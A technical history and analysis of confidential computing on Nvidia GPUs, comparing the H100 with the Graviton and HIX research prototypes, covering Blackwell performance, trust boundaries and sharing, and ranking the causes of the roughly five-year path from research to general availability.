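1. When the host assigns the GPU to the CVM, a trusted component on the CPU side authenticates the GPU through SPDM and collects its measurements.
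2. That component checks the measurements against its security policy and passes the evidence to the CVM, which decides whether to accept the GPU.
3. Hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic between them. Any switch along the way has to support passing the encrypted packets through.
4. The IOMMU, the unit that controls devices' access to memory, allows the GPU to read and write the CVM's private memory directly.

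The CPU's cores then no longer have to encrypt data or copy it into a shared buffer. In the slowdown formula, Be rises towards Bp, and the job that took 4.3 times as long would run at close to its normal speed. Programs could also become simpler and safer, because driver developers would not have to decide separately how to protect each kind of message. Several of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found came from such decisions.

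Customers have to trust the GPU more in return. An H100 can access only the pages that a CVM has marked as shared, so a compromised H100 could not read the rest of the CVM's memory on its own. With direct access, the GPU can read private memory too, and in Intel's design it formally becomes part of the CVM's trusted computing base.

H100 owners cannot get this feature through an update. Nertney and Mandakolathur offer it only for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible CPU.

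### What Blackwell's software delivered

Blackwell's software arrived later than its hardware. In their August 2025 paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Blackwell mode in which a CVM can have up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink traffic. They list direct access as an option but elsewhere call it a future feature. According to that month's release notes, the software supported only one B200, a Blackwell server GPU, per CVM, and only with a bounce buffer.

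The multi-GPU mode appears to have followed. In a later post, Nvidia says that servers with B200 or B300 GPUs support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. This encryption restores the protection between GPUs that Nvidia presented for the H100 in 2023 but left out of Protected PCIe.

Direct access took longer. Gu and colleagues report that the release notes for version 590 of the driver still listed only bounce buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the kernel's first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, with more planned for later versions.

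Nvidia also brought confidential computing to the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory is outside the GPU package. Graviton and the H100 leave GPU memory unencrypted because it is inside the package. That reasoning does not apply to this card, so Nvidia encrypts the traffic between the GPU and its memory. The release notes mention encryption but not the tags and counters that a CPU enclave uses to detect altered or replayed data, so it is unclear how well the card resists an attacker who can write to its memory chips.

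### Language models on Blackwell

Faster GPUs have not solved the transfer problem, because data still passes through encrypted bounce buffers. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested the RTX PRO 6000 and the B300 with Intel TDX. They work at Phala, which sells confidential computing services. Matrix multiplication on the B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, but language-model servers lost between 13% and 27% of their throughput.

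The cause was the path between the CVM and the GPU. A program normally starts several data copies at once and keeps working while they run. In confidential mode, running the secure copies in parallel brought no speedup, and calls that should have returned immediately made the program wait. Each small transfer also had a fixed delay. In one test of text generation with vLLM, small allocations and copies took 44 times as long as usual, although they moved hardly any data.

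Servers often keep a language model's intermediate results for earlier text in a KV cache, which they may move to host memory to free space on the GPU. Confidential mode could also more than double the time needed to move the cache back to the GPU when a conversation resumes.

Much of the loss was avoidable. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the lost performance, and that moving the waiting to a separate thread recovered up to 92% when the server was handling many requests. A 20% loss would shrink to about 9% with the first change and, at best, to under 2% with the second. These are a vendor's measurements of its own improvements, but they agree with Yang and colleagues' finding that many small operations reduced the H100's performance more than the volume of data did.

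Nvidia advertises inference at "up to 98%" of normal performance. That figure is the best case, so a loss of 27% in other cases would not contradict it. Customers with long-running requests and large batches can expect to come close to 98%, but those whose servers make many small transfers have reason to test their own software first.

### Rubin and the remaining H100 limits

With Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Nvidia extends the protected area from one server to a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 GPUs, 36 Nvidia CPUs and the links between them in a single security domain. A model too large for eight GPUs could then run entirely under protection. It is unclear from Nvidia's description whether customers can already use all of this. On Blackwell, the software lagged months behind the announced features, and longer for direct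 access.

H100 customers still have to copy data through the slow bounce buffer. They can assign a CVM either one GPU or eight GPUs connected by unencrypted links. Many large training systems depend on network cards sending data directly to GPUs, but Nvidia's 2025 software did not support this for confidential GPUs. It also still rejected calls to cudaHostRegister. In 2023 Nvidia had presented a mode for dividing a confidential H100 among several customers, but the release notes list no such mode.

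## What changed between the prototypes and the H100

The H100's confidential mode has features of both prototypes, but it isolates a larger unit than either.

| | Graviton (2018) | HIX (2019) | H100 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of isolation | One application's context on the GPU | One application's context on the GPU | A whole GPU with one CVM |
| GPU driver | In the operating system, untrusted | In an SGX enclave, trusted | In the CVM, trusted |
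| CPU TEE required | Yes, in a cloud | Yes, SGX with new instructions | Yes, a CVM |
| Hardware changed | GPU command processor and PCIe controller | CPU and PCIe root complex | GPU |
| Where encryption runs | Software on the CPU; a GPU kernel for data and the command processor for commands | Software on the CPU and a GPU kernel | Software on the CPU; hardware engines on the GPU |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, trusted because it is inside the package | Unencrypted, with physical attacks out of scope | Unencrypted, trusted because it is inside the package |
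| Attestation | GPU report backed by a key in the chip | SGX report on the driver, which checks the GPU's BIOS | GPU report backed by a key in the chip, plus a CPU report |
| Sharing between users | Yes, and the GPU keeps them apart | Yes, and the driver keeps them apart | No |

### A changed GPU with a trusted driver

Like Graviton, the H100 has security hardware on the GPU, including a permanent secret key used to prove that the GPU is genuine. It also relies on a trusted driver inside a CPU TEE, as HIX does. Combining these two approaches avoids some of the hardest work in each prototype.

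HIX had to protect the whole path from the driver to the GPU, because an unmodified GPU accepts any command that reaches it. The H100 shares keys with its driver, so it can check where a command came from. A hypervisor that diverts the driver's traffic gets only ciphertext, and an attacker on the bus cannot forge a valid command. Nvidia could therefore use the general-purpose confidential virtual machines (CVMs) that AMD and Intel had designed, without needing new CPU instructions from either company.

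Graviton's GPU had a key, but the driver was untrusted, so the GPU had to check every change to the page tables. The H100 does not need those checks, partly because of differences in who shares the GPU.

The two GPU designs also differ in what they measure. Graviton's command processor could hash any range of a customer's GPU memory, and the runtime used this to check its decryption kernel. The H100 decrypts data in hardware, so it has no decryption kernel to check. Its attestation report covers only firmware and settings.

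Both designs trust memory inside the package, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of performance and cost, lists the H100's unencrypted memory as one of that GPU's main security issues. It also says the later B100 encrypts its in-package memory. That claim is doubtful, because NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is outside the package.

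### One customer per GPU

Suppose again that page P holds a victim's matrix and a driver writes a page-table entry that lets another program read P. Graviton stops this by checking who owns the page. On an H100 in confidential mode, the hypervisor has assigned the whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine, so the driver and every program it serves belong to the same customer. A false entry could expose the matrix to another of that customer's programs, but not to another customer's.

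Each of Graviton's four rules for protecting P has a simpler counterpart on the H100:

- No other customer can map P, because no other customer has a context on the GPU.
- Only the customer's own driver can arrange for P to be unmapped.
- A firewall keeps the host out of protected memory, much as Graviton's range checks did.
- The firmware wipes the whole GPU before another customer can use it.

The firewall only has to know whether an address lies in the protected region. It does not have to know who owns each page.

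Trusting the driver mainly makes memory management simpler. A trusted driver can decide for itself which program gets which page, and it can move data to close gaps between allocations, which Graviton's driver could not do. Saving memory was probably not the reason for the change, because at Graviton's rate of 64 bits for every 4 KB page, an ownership table for an 80 GB GPU would take up about 160 MB, or 0.2% of its memory.

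### The loss of sharing

Suppose four customers each need 10 GB of GPU memory. Graviton could put all four on one 80 GB GPU and give any of them more pages later. In the H100's confidential mode, they need four GPUs, each with 70 GB unused. The loss is small for a customer whose model fills the GPU, but it makes confidential computing expensive for small models and occasional requests.

Volos and colleagues had rejected dividing GPU memory into fixed shares because doing so leaves resources idle. Assigning a whole GPU to one CVM is the coarsest version of that approach. Nvidia also planned to use fixed shares to divide an H100 among several CVMs, through a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the hypervisor would create the instances without being able to read them, and extra hardware protections would separate the instances from each other.

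In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still listed only modes that assign whole GPUs. Even a single customer had trouble filling a GPU with small jobs, because the software at that time did not support Nvidia's Multi-Process Service, which lets several processes run GPU kernels at once.

In return, customers get some protection that the prototypes did not offer. Gu and colleagues cite research on cache side channels, code injection and weaknesses in MIG's isolation. These attacks typically require direct access to the victim's GPU. On an H100 with one customer, an outsider would first have to break into the CVM. Graviton and HIX let strangers share a GPU but left side channels out of their threat models. Sharing an H100 through confidential MIG would bring back some of that risk.

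### A larger trusted computing base

Graviton required customers to trust the application, the GPU runtime, and the hardware and its firmware. With HIX, they also had to trust the driver. For the H100, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud mark everything in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) as trusted, including the application, CUDA, Nvidia's kernel driver and a complete guest operating system. Customers also have to trust the firmware on the GPU's security microcontrollers.

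Most of this software runs on the customer's side of the boundary, so the cloud operator cannot simply replace it. But the operator supplies the CVM's network and storage, and a bug in how the guest operating system handles either could let an attacker into the CVM. An attacker who took over the operating system and the driver could configure the H100 and read the customer's data, whereas in Graviton the same attacker could not read protected GPU memory.

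The boundary around the CVM has also had flaws. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on weaknesses in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on weaknesses in Intel's TDX, and note that fixing them requires firmware and microcode updates. Even a customer whose software has no bugs therefore depends on the cloud company to install those updates promptly.

The H100's arrangement is safer than HIX's in one respect. All of HIX's customers sent their work to one driver, which held all their keys. Each CVM on an H100 server loads its own copy of the driver, so an attacker who exploits a bug in one copy gets only one customer's data. The attacker would have to break out of that CVM or break into another one to reach other customers' data.

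### Why CUDA programs could stay as they were

The larger trusted computing base made the H100 easier to use. An SGX enclave protects part of an application, so a programmer must decide which code and data belong inside. Enclave code also cannot make system calls, which an ordinary CUDA program needs to reach the GPU driver.

Both prototypes replaced part of the software that CUDA programs normally use. Graviton used a modified runtime, and HIX used a new library that passed requests to the enclave that ran the driver.

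A CVM contains a whole operating system. When a program calls CUDA, the library makes its usual system calls to the guest operating system, which passes them to Nvidia's driver, all inside the CVM. The driver encrypts whatever has to go to the GPU, so the program does not need special code for confidential mode. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud give this as a reason Nvidia chose CVMs over SGX.

CVMs also suit programs that use a lot of data. SGX's default protected region held less than a tenth of the data that HIX's largest matrix programs copied, and an enclave that needed more memory had to move encrypted pages in and out of the region. A CVM encrypts all of its private memory, so these programs can run without this paging.

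SGX also had problems outside GPU computing. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI, attributes SGX's limited adoption to complex development, poor software compatibility and performance overheads. Nvidia's customers would have faced the same problems if the company had built the H100's confidential computing mode around enclaves.

*Confidential LLM Inference* confirms that CUDA applications can run on the H100 without changes. This holds for most machine-learning software but not for every CUDA program, because Nvidia's list of exceptions is fairly long. As of August 2025, Nvidia's software rejected several functions that copy data between the host and CUDA arrays, a memory format often used for images. It also could not share GPU memory with graphics systems such as OpenGL and Vulkan, or run a common function for timing GPU work. Nvidia expected 11 of its sample programs to fail,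 many of them for image processing.

### Copying 64 MB

Hardware encryption on the GPU made secure copying much faster. In Graviton's prototype, copying 64 MB took 11.05 milliseconds without protection and 176.87 with it. In 2023, Nvidia gave a speed of roughly 4 GB/s for secure copying on the H100, at which the same copy would take about 17 milliseconds.

The comparison shows the scale of the change but is not a benchmark, because the computers, GPUs, buses and encryption methods all differ. The H100 figure is also calculated from Nvidia's bandwidth number and leaves out the fixed delay at the start of each copy.

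Graviton's time breaks down as follows:

| Step | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | 11.05 |
| Encryption on the CPU | 25.45 |
| Authentication on the CPU | 51.79 |
| Authentication on the GPU | 0.58 |
| Decryption on the GPU | 87.98 |

Even if an engine on the GPU had done its part instantly, the copy would still have taken about 88 milliseconds, most of it spent on authentication on the CPU. Volos and colleagues chose the SHA-3 hash function because it can process many pieces of data in parallel, which suits a GPU but not a CPU. The H100's copy engines handle AES-GCM in hardware, so Nvidia could use a cipher that CPUs also run quickly.

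HIX's overhead was in the same range as Graviton's. The HIX matrix tests imply about 2 milliseconds of extra time per megabyte, or nearly 130 milliseconds for 64 MB.

Ordinary copying also became faster. If an unprotected H100 copies at 50 GB/s, it copies 64 MB in 1.3 milliseconds, and protection makes the copy take 12.5 times as long. In Graviton's prototype, the factor was 16. The relative slowdown therefore fell by only about a fifth, although the secure copy became about ten times as fast.

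### Influence and resemblance

Microsoft's 2022 account of the A100's partial mode is evidence that Graviton influenced its plans. Microsoft writes that its confidential computing researchers "defined a vision for confidential AI powered by confidential GPUs" and names two papers, Graviton and *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors*, as the source.

In March 2023, Microsoft said it had collaborated extensively with Nvidia for three years, which means the work began around 2020, two years after Graviton. Delignat-Lavaud, one of the two speakers who presented the H100's mode that month, worked at Microsoft. He and Rogers say that Microsoft took customers' feedback on the limits of the A100 preview and worked with Nvidia on stronger guarantees.

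Microsoft's 2022 account lists what its research had found a confidential GPU would need:

- a mode that isolates all sensitive state from the host
- a root of trust on the GPU chip that can attest to its firmware
- a driver that checks the attestation and encrypts all traffic with the GPU
- hardware encryption between GPUs
- support in the guest operating system and hypervisor for attaching a GPU to a CPU TEE

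The H100 design that Nvidia and Microsoft presented a year later had all five features on Microsoft's list, although the first software left out secure links between GPUs. The isolated mode and the root of trust have clear precedents in Graviton, but the driver's role does not, because Graviton's central idea was to leave the driver untrusted. Microsoft's list also omits Graviton's page ownership table, so although the company still had the same goal in 2022, it had dropped much of the mechanism.

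This evidence suggests that Graviton influenced what Microsoft asked for, but not that Nvidia's engineers copied its design. Microsoft also had a reason to credit its own researchers. Nvidia says the A100's protected memory came from hardware that prevented films from being copied, and the H100 developed that approach further. The H100's protected region looks much like Graviton's, but that history is enough to explain the similarity.

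Both designs also trust memory inside the GPU package. That memory is difficult to tap, and encrypting it would take extra hardware, so two teams could easily have made the same decision independently.

The only evidence that HIX influenced the H100 is that the two designs are similar. Gu and colleagues list HIX with Graviton as early research on confidential GPUs, which shows that it came first but not that Nvidia used it. Nvidia did not need HIX's example to put the driver inside the customer's virtual machine. That was the natural place once Nvidia had chosen CVMs, because the driver already ran there when a cloud company assigned a GPU to an ordinary virtual machine.

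## Why the product took about five years

Volos and colleagues presented Graviton in October 2018, and customers could first try the H100's confidential mode in July 2023. Several companies were working at once for long stretches of those 57 months, but there was at least one stretch when Nvidia may not have been working on the idea.

| Date | Event | Months after Graviton |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Graviton presented | 0 |
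| April 2019 | HIX presented | 6 |
| About March 2020 | Microsoft and Nvidia begin to collaborate | 17 |
| May 2020 | Graphcore's development board; Nvidia announces the A100 | 19 |
| Mid-2020 | SPDM gains a key exchange | about 21 |
| March 2021 | AMD sells processors with SEV-SNP | 29 |
| September 2021 | Nvidia applies for a patent on TEEs that span several GPUs | 35 |
| March 2022 | Nvidia announces the H100; Azure opens the A100 preview | 41 |
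| July 2022 | Azure's SEV-SNP virtual machines become generally available; Linux 5.19 | 45 |
| January 2023 | Intel launches processors with TDX for selected cloud companies | 51 |
| July 2023 | Early access to the H100's confidential mode | 57 |
| April 2024 | General availability for one GPU per CVM | 66 |

### How the end points change the answer

The H100 was announced 41 months after Graviton. Early access followed 16 months later and general availability 9 months after that, for a total of five and a half years. The wait for either early access or general availability was therefore about five years.

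NVIDIA dates early access to July 2023, while McDowell (2024), in *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing*, gives August. McDowell, writing on 30 April 2024, puts general availability in that week.

Counting from HIX takes six months off each figure, so general availability came exactly five years after HIX. Customers willing to accept the A100's partial protection could apply for Azure's preview after 41 months, but those whose models needed several GPUs had to wait until 2025, more than six years after Graviton. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* dates the general availability of the company's "Secure AI" offering to 23 April 2025, and NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes describe passing several Hopper GPUs to one CVM.

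### When Nvidia's own work began

Those counts all start with other people's research. In a blog post on 24 March 2023, antdl mentioned that Microsoft and Nvidia had collaborated for three years, which puts the start of their work at about March 2020. Three years is a round number, so that date could be off by several months.

Nvidia's engineers have described the order of their work, from film protection through the A100 to the H100, without dating it.

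Patents give firmer dates. *Implementing trusted executing environments across multiple processor devices* (Rogers, Overby et al., 2025) describes a GPU with a secure execution mode and a protected memory region, and a key that protects data moving between accelerators. Nvidia filed the application on 24 September 2021, six months before it announced the H100. US applicants can't add new inventions to an application after filing it, so the team must have worked out at least this much by the filing date. Philip Rogers, the first of the ten inventors, later presented the H100's design with Delignat-Lavaud.

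A later Nvidia patent application, on protecting code and data, is much closer to the finished H100, describing the firewalls, the encrypting copy engines, the bounce buffers and the developer mode. It claims priority from a provisional application, a preliminary filing that reserves a date, which Nvidia filed on 21 March 2022. Nvidia announced the H100 the same month, and companies usually file before they reveal an invention, so the date probably reflects the launch more than the progress of the engineering. The full text appeared in September 2023 and may include details that the provisional filing lacked.

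The invention had to come before the patent application, so Nvidia had probably begun work on the full mode by early 2021. Its collaboration with Microsoft makes a start in 2020 plausible. On that estimate, Nvidia took between three and four years to reach general availability. No public evidence shows that it was working on a confidential GPU during the first year and a half after Graviton, although companies seldom announce such projects.

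The 2021 application also covers encrypted traffic between GPUs, which Nvidia did not deliver until Blackwell.

### The deadline for the H100's hardware

The most direct evidence about the timing comes from the Nvidia engineers who requested the H100's confidential computing features. They say that the hardware's development was already in a late phase when they made the request. Teams across the company then found a way to fit the features in.

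New firmware can change how a GPU behaves, but it cannot add a firewall or an encryption engine that the chip lacks. A team that misses the deadline for one generation therefore has to wait for the next. *Honeycomb*, by Mai and colleagues, criticizes this kind of lead time. Nvidia announced the A100 in May 2020 and, 22 months later, the H100.

The Graviton paper probably appeared too late for its idea to be built into the A100. Nvidia announced that GPU only 19 months after the paper, and a large chip spends many of its last months of development in manufacturing and testing. Nvidia would have had to adopt the idea almost at once to include it.

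A rough calculation shows how much the missed generation could have mattered. The 66 months divide as follows:

19 (Graviton to A100) + 22 (A100 to H100) + 25 (H100 to general availability) = 66

If Nvidia had built the full mode into the A100 and then needed the same 25 months to finish the software and release it, general availability would have come in June 2022 instead of April 2024. The lack of the full mode in the A100 therefore explains at most about a third of the wait. The share is probably smaller, because software for confidential virtual machines was less mature in 2020 and Nvidia would have needed more than 25 months.

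The late request is also evidence that the circuits were not the hard part. Nvidia added them to a chip whose development was well advanced, so they can't have needed five years of design. The team had a head start because the film protection and the SEC2 microcontroller already existed. It also took a risk, because customers would have had to wait for Blackwell if the request had come too late for the H100.

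### What Graphcore's board proves

Graphcore had a development board with working security hardware in May 2020, 19 months after Graviton. This is strong evidence that a chip company could design and manufacture the necessary circuits in much less than five years.

The team was better placed than most, though. It included two of Graviton's authors, and Microsoft had applied for a patent on Graviton in June 2018, so they had been working on the problem for some time before the paper came out. The chip was also easier to protect, because an IPU follows a fixed plan.

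The board is much weaker evidence about how soon Graphcore could have sold a product. Vaswani and colleagues attributed its weaknesses against physical attack to "implementation constraints". A cloud company can't ask customers to entrust medical records to a board with such gaps, even though a research team can publish results from it and list the remedies as future work.

The researchers also postponed the software for pairing an IPU with a CPU TEE, a problem Nvidia had to solve. Unlike Graphcore's team, Nvidia also had to keep years of existing CUDA programs working.

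When Vaswani and colleagues presented their paper in July 2023, they still called the security features of Graphcore's 38-month-old board experimental. Nvidia opened early access to the H100's confidential computing mode that same month. The comparison suggests that turning working circuits into a product takes longer than making the circuits, although Graphcore may also have had commercial reasons for going no further.

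### Waiting for the CPU

When Graviton appeared, the CPU protection that the H100's design relies on was not yet on sale either. AMD's processors could already encrypt a virtual machine's memory, but they lacked the strong integrity protection against a malicious hypervisor that SEV-SNP later added. AMD (2021) began selling processors with SEV-SNP on 15 March 2021, when Microsoft was testing virtual machines on them in a private preview. *Latest innovations in Azure confidential computing* (VikasBhatia, 2022) announced the general availability of these virtual machines on 19 July 2022.

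The processors were available a year before the H100 was announced, but most Azure customers could not rent a CVM that used SEV-SNP until four months after the announcement.

Both guest and host operating systems needed changes. The guest, which runs inside a CVM, has to keep track of which of its memory is private. The host has to create and manage CVMs without being able to read them. Linux 5.19, which Linus Torvalds released on 31 July 2022 (Torvalds 2022, *Linux 5.19*), added support for both SEV-SNP and TDX (*5.19 Merge window, part 1*), but the TDX code covered only the guest side (Linux kernel mailing list, *x86/tdx for 5.19*).

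Host support took longer. AMD maintained its own version of the host code for a long time while Linux developers reviewed it, according to Phoronix's *Initial AMD SEV-SNP KVM Guest VM Support Merged Into Linux 6.11*. Linux developers merged the code into the standard kernel in version 6.11, in 2024, after Nvidia had declared the H100's confidential computing mode generally available.

Nvidia therefore released the product before standard Linux supported it. Its example configuration for early access used a pre-release version of the 5.19 kernel on both host and guest. At general availability, customers still needed modified kernels for both AMD and Intel processors. Nvidia expected the standard 6.9 kernel to support both sides, but AMD's host code took longer. By August 2025, Nvidia accepted Linux 6.11 or later on AMD hosts, but Intel hosts still needed a modified kernel.

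Azure did not depend on Linux for its hosts because it has its own hypervisor, Hyper-V. Microsoft still had to change Hyper-V before a CVM could use a GPU. Ordinary CVMs did not need this change, so their launch on Azure in July 2022 did not mean they were ready for a confidential GPU.

Intel was later than AMD. Its Sapphire Rapids processors needed 12 respins, or revised versions of the chip, and their launch slipped from 2021 to 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Sapphire Rapids Formal Launch Date Revealed*. Intel launched them on 10 January 2023 (Intel, 2023). The next day, *Intel's New Xeon Chip Pushes Confidential Computing to the Cloud* (Shah, 2023) reported that the company's confidential computing feature was coming to all the major cloud providers, starting with Azure.

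Only custom versions of Sapphire Rapids had TDX enabled, and Intel supplied them to selected cloud companies. Intel planned to offer TDX to everyone on the next generation, Emerald Rapids, and expected server makers to sell systems with those processors from the first quarter of 2024. Nvidia followed with its general release in April and listed Emerald Rapids as the supported Intel processor.

Nvidia could have released the H100's confidential computing mode for AMD servers alone, because it had worked with AMD processors since early access began. So the timing doesn't show that Nvidia was waiting for Intel. Intel's delay mainly affected customers who already used Intel servers or wanted to.

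AMD's schedule set a firmer limit. Nvidia's eventual design needed a whole confidential virtual machine on the CPU, so Nvidia could not have sold it before AMD began selling processors with SEV-SNP in March 2021. Nvidia could have begun designing earlier, because AMD had published a description of SEV-SNP in 2020. Waiting for the processors would have delayed a confidential A100, but it doesn't explain why the H100's confidential mode arrived as late as 2023, because AMD had been selling them for a year when Nvidia announced the H100.

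### SPDM and the identity of each GPU

DMTF, the industry group that maintains SPDM, published version 1.0 in 2019. That version let a host authenticate a device and read measurements of its firmware. Version 1.1, in mid-2020, added the key exchange and encrypted sessions that the H100 needs.

SPDM was probably available early enough not to delay the H100, since Nvidia requested its hardware features late in development. The A100's partial mode had already used SPDM. Graphcore's team designed its own key exchange instead of using the standard. SPDM saved Nvidia from having to do the same and gave CPU and GPU makers a shared method.

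Nvidia also didn't wait for the standards that give a GPU direct access to a CVM's private memory. It accepted slower copying and had a product sooner.

Device identity took more work, but Nvidia had done much of it for other reasons. Nvidia dates its authenticated firmware to the V100, which was already on sale when Graviton appeared. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions, and defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip to make it skip a check. The A100 already had a unique identity and a certificate from the factory.

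For the H100, Nvidia still had to develop some of the hardware, such as the root of trust on the chip, and the services behind attestation. Nobody could compute the reference measurements for a piece of firmware until it was final, but Nvidia could build the servers and the checking software while the chips were still in production.

Attestation was still incomplete when early access began. insideHPC's *Intel, NVIDIA to Collaborate on Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (2023) reported that July that Intel was working with Nvidia on a service to attest H100s through Intel's forthcoming Project Amber. Nvidia opened early access with its own verifiers, without waiting for the joint service. Missing services may have delayed some customers, particularly those who wanted one company to check both the CPU and the GPU.

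### From the announcement to general availability

Nvidia released the first software for the H100's confidential computing features 16 months after announcing the chip. That early-access release required a minimum version of the card's VBIOS, which is replaceable firmware, but not a revised chip, so the circuits were probably in place well before then.

Nvidia says it had to create secure firmware and microcode for the GPU, new paths through the CUDA driver, and procedures for checking attestation reports. Gu and colleagues describe substantial changes to almost every layer between an application and the GPU, including the CUDA runtime, both parts of the driver, and the unified memory system. Nvidia needed these changes so that customers could keep using their existing programs.

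The mode also had to work with software that Nvidia did not control. Nvidia's example configuration for early access specified an H100 PCIe card and an AMD processor, with minimum BIOS versions for servers from ASRock Rack and Supermicro. It also specified a development branch of QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machine, and a particular revision of the virtual machine's firmware. These requirements suggest that the surrounding software was only just ready in July 2023.

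Nvidia could develop and test early versions of the encrypted session and data transfers before the H100, on Ampere GPUs, whose partial mode already used them. But protected code, encrypted launches and the new copy engines existed only on Hopper, and engineers could not fully test them without finished chips. Nvidia has not said how much of the 16 months went to each of firmware, drivers, attestation and problems with CPU platforms.

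The next nine months are better documented. After the early release, Nvidia's engineers said that general availability would follow once they had improved performance and allowed enough "security soak time", a period of use in which flaws can surface before customers depend on the software. When Nvidia announced general availability, it listed performance optimizations and a hardened driver as improvements, which matches the plan.

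In its announcement, the company gave a different reason for the timing, the "overwhelming success" of early access. That success may have encouraged the company to continue, but the engineers' explanation is more convincing because they gave it in advance and the release matched it. Soak time is also hard to shorten, because adding programmers speeds up writing a driver but not the months of use that follow.

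### Whether anyone was asking for it

With its resources, Nvidia might have started in 2018 if enough customers had wanted a confidential GPU. All the direct statements about demand come from later years and from companies with a commercial interest in it.

In 2022, Microsoft pointed to governments, banks and hospitals, and to privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its most specific example was Bosch Research, which was training models for self-driving cars on street recordings that showed faces and number plates. Bosch could not practically ask every pedestrian for consent. Its other possible legal basis, a legitimate interest in the data, required it to show that no less intrusive method would work. Confidential computing could help by limiting which algorithms could access the recordings.

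A year later, antdl began Microsoft's case for the H100 with ChatGPT and the private questions people ask chatbots. In 2024, NVIDIA wrote that many customers could not risk putting their data in the cloud, and mentioned large language models in particular.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, eight months after Nvidia announced the H100, so the boom it started cannot explain why Nvidia put the features into the chip. The boom may have led Nvidia to spend more on the software afterwards, but neither company claims this.

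These statements don't show how much demand there was in 2018 and 2019. Microsoft's researchers clearly wanted a confidential GPU by then, because they had designed one, but their interest doesn't show that customers would have ordered thousands of chips. Few customers could have used a confidential GPU before they could rent a CVM to go with it. Nvidia's engineers don't mention a customer request in their account of how the idea arose. Weak early demand is a plausible reason for Nvidia's late start, but this is a guess.

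### Which steps had to wait

Several parts of the work overlapped. DMTF was finishing SPDM and AMD was preparing SEV-SNP as Nvidia and Microsoft began to collaborate. Linux developers worked on CVM support before and after Nvidia announced the H100. Nvidia could build its attestation services and part of its driver during the same period. The projects' durations would therefore add up to much more than five years.

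The steps that determined the release date had to happen in order:

1. Nvidia decided to build a confidential GPU and requested the features before the H100's design closed.
2. The factory produced chips with those features and a private key in each.
3. Nvidia finished the firmware and drivers on those chips, then published reference measurements for them.
4. Early customers used the mode with a working CVM while Nvidia improved and hardened the driver.
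5. Nvidia declared the mode generally available.

The following ranking depends on how much of the 66 months each cause could account for along that path:

| Rank | Cause | Time it could explain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia's late start and the fixed schedule of GPU generations | Much of the 41 months before the announcement | The late request is documented; its effect on the date is inferred |
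| 2 | Firmware, driver and CUDA work, then optimization and soak time | Most of the 25 months after the announcement | The work and the reasons for the last 9 months are documented; its share of the first 16 is inferred |
| 3 | CPU TEEs and their operating system support | The period before March 2021, and perhaps part of the 16 months | The dates are documented; the delay is inferred |
| 4 | Weak early demand | Perhaps the first 17 months, through the late start | Inferred |
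| 5 | Device identity and attestation services | Perhaps part of the 16 months | The work is documented; the delay is inferred |
| 6 | SPDM | Little | Its effect is inferred |
| 7 | The difficulty of the circuits | Little beyond ordinary chip development | Inferred from the late request and Graphcore's board |

Demand is the hardest cause to rank. If Nvidia started late because too few customers were asking for the product, demand explains the first cause and should rank first. It ranks fourth because no one at Nvidia has given that reason, and the company could also have waited because SEV-SNP was not ready or because its engineers were busy with other features. The first two causes would probably keep their ranks even if Nvidia published the exact date of the hardware request, since together they cover the only steps that no other company could have done for Nvidia.
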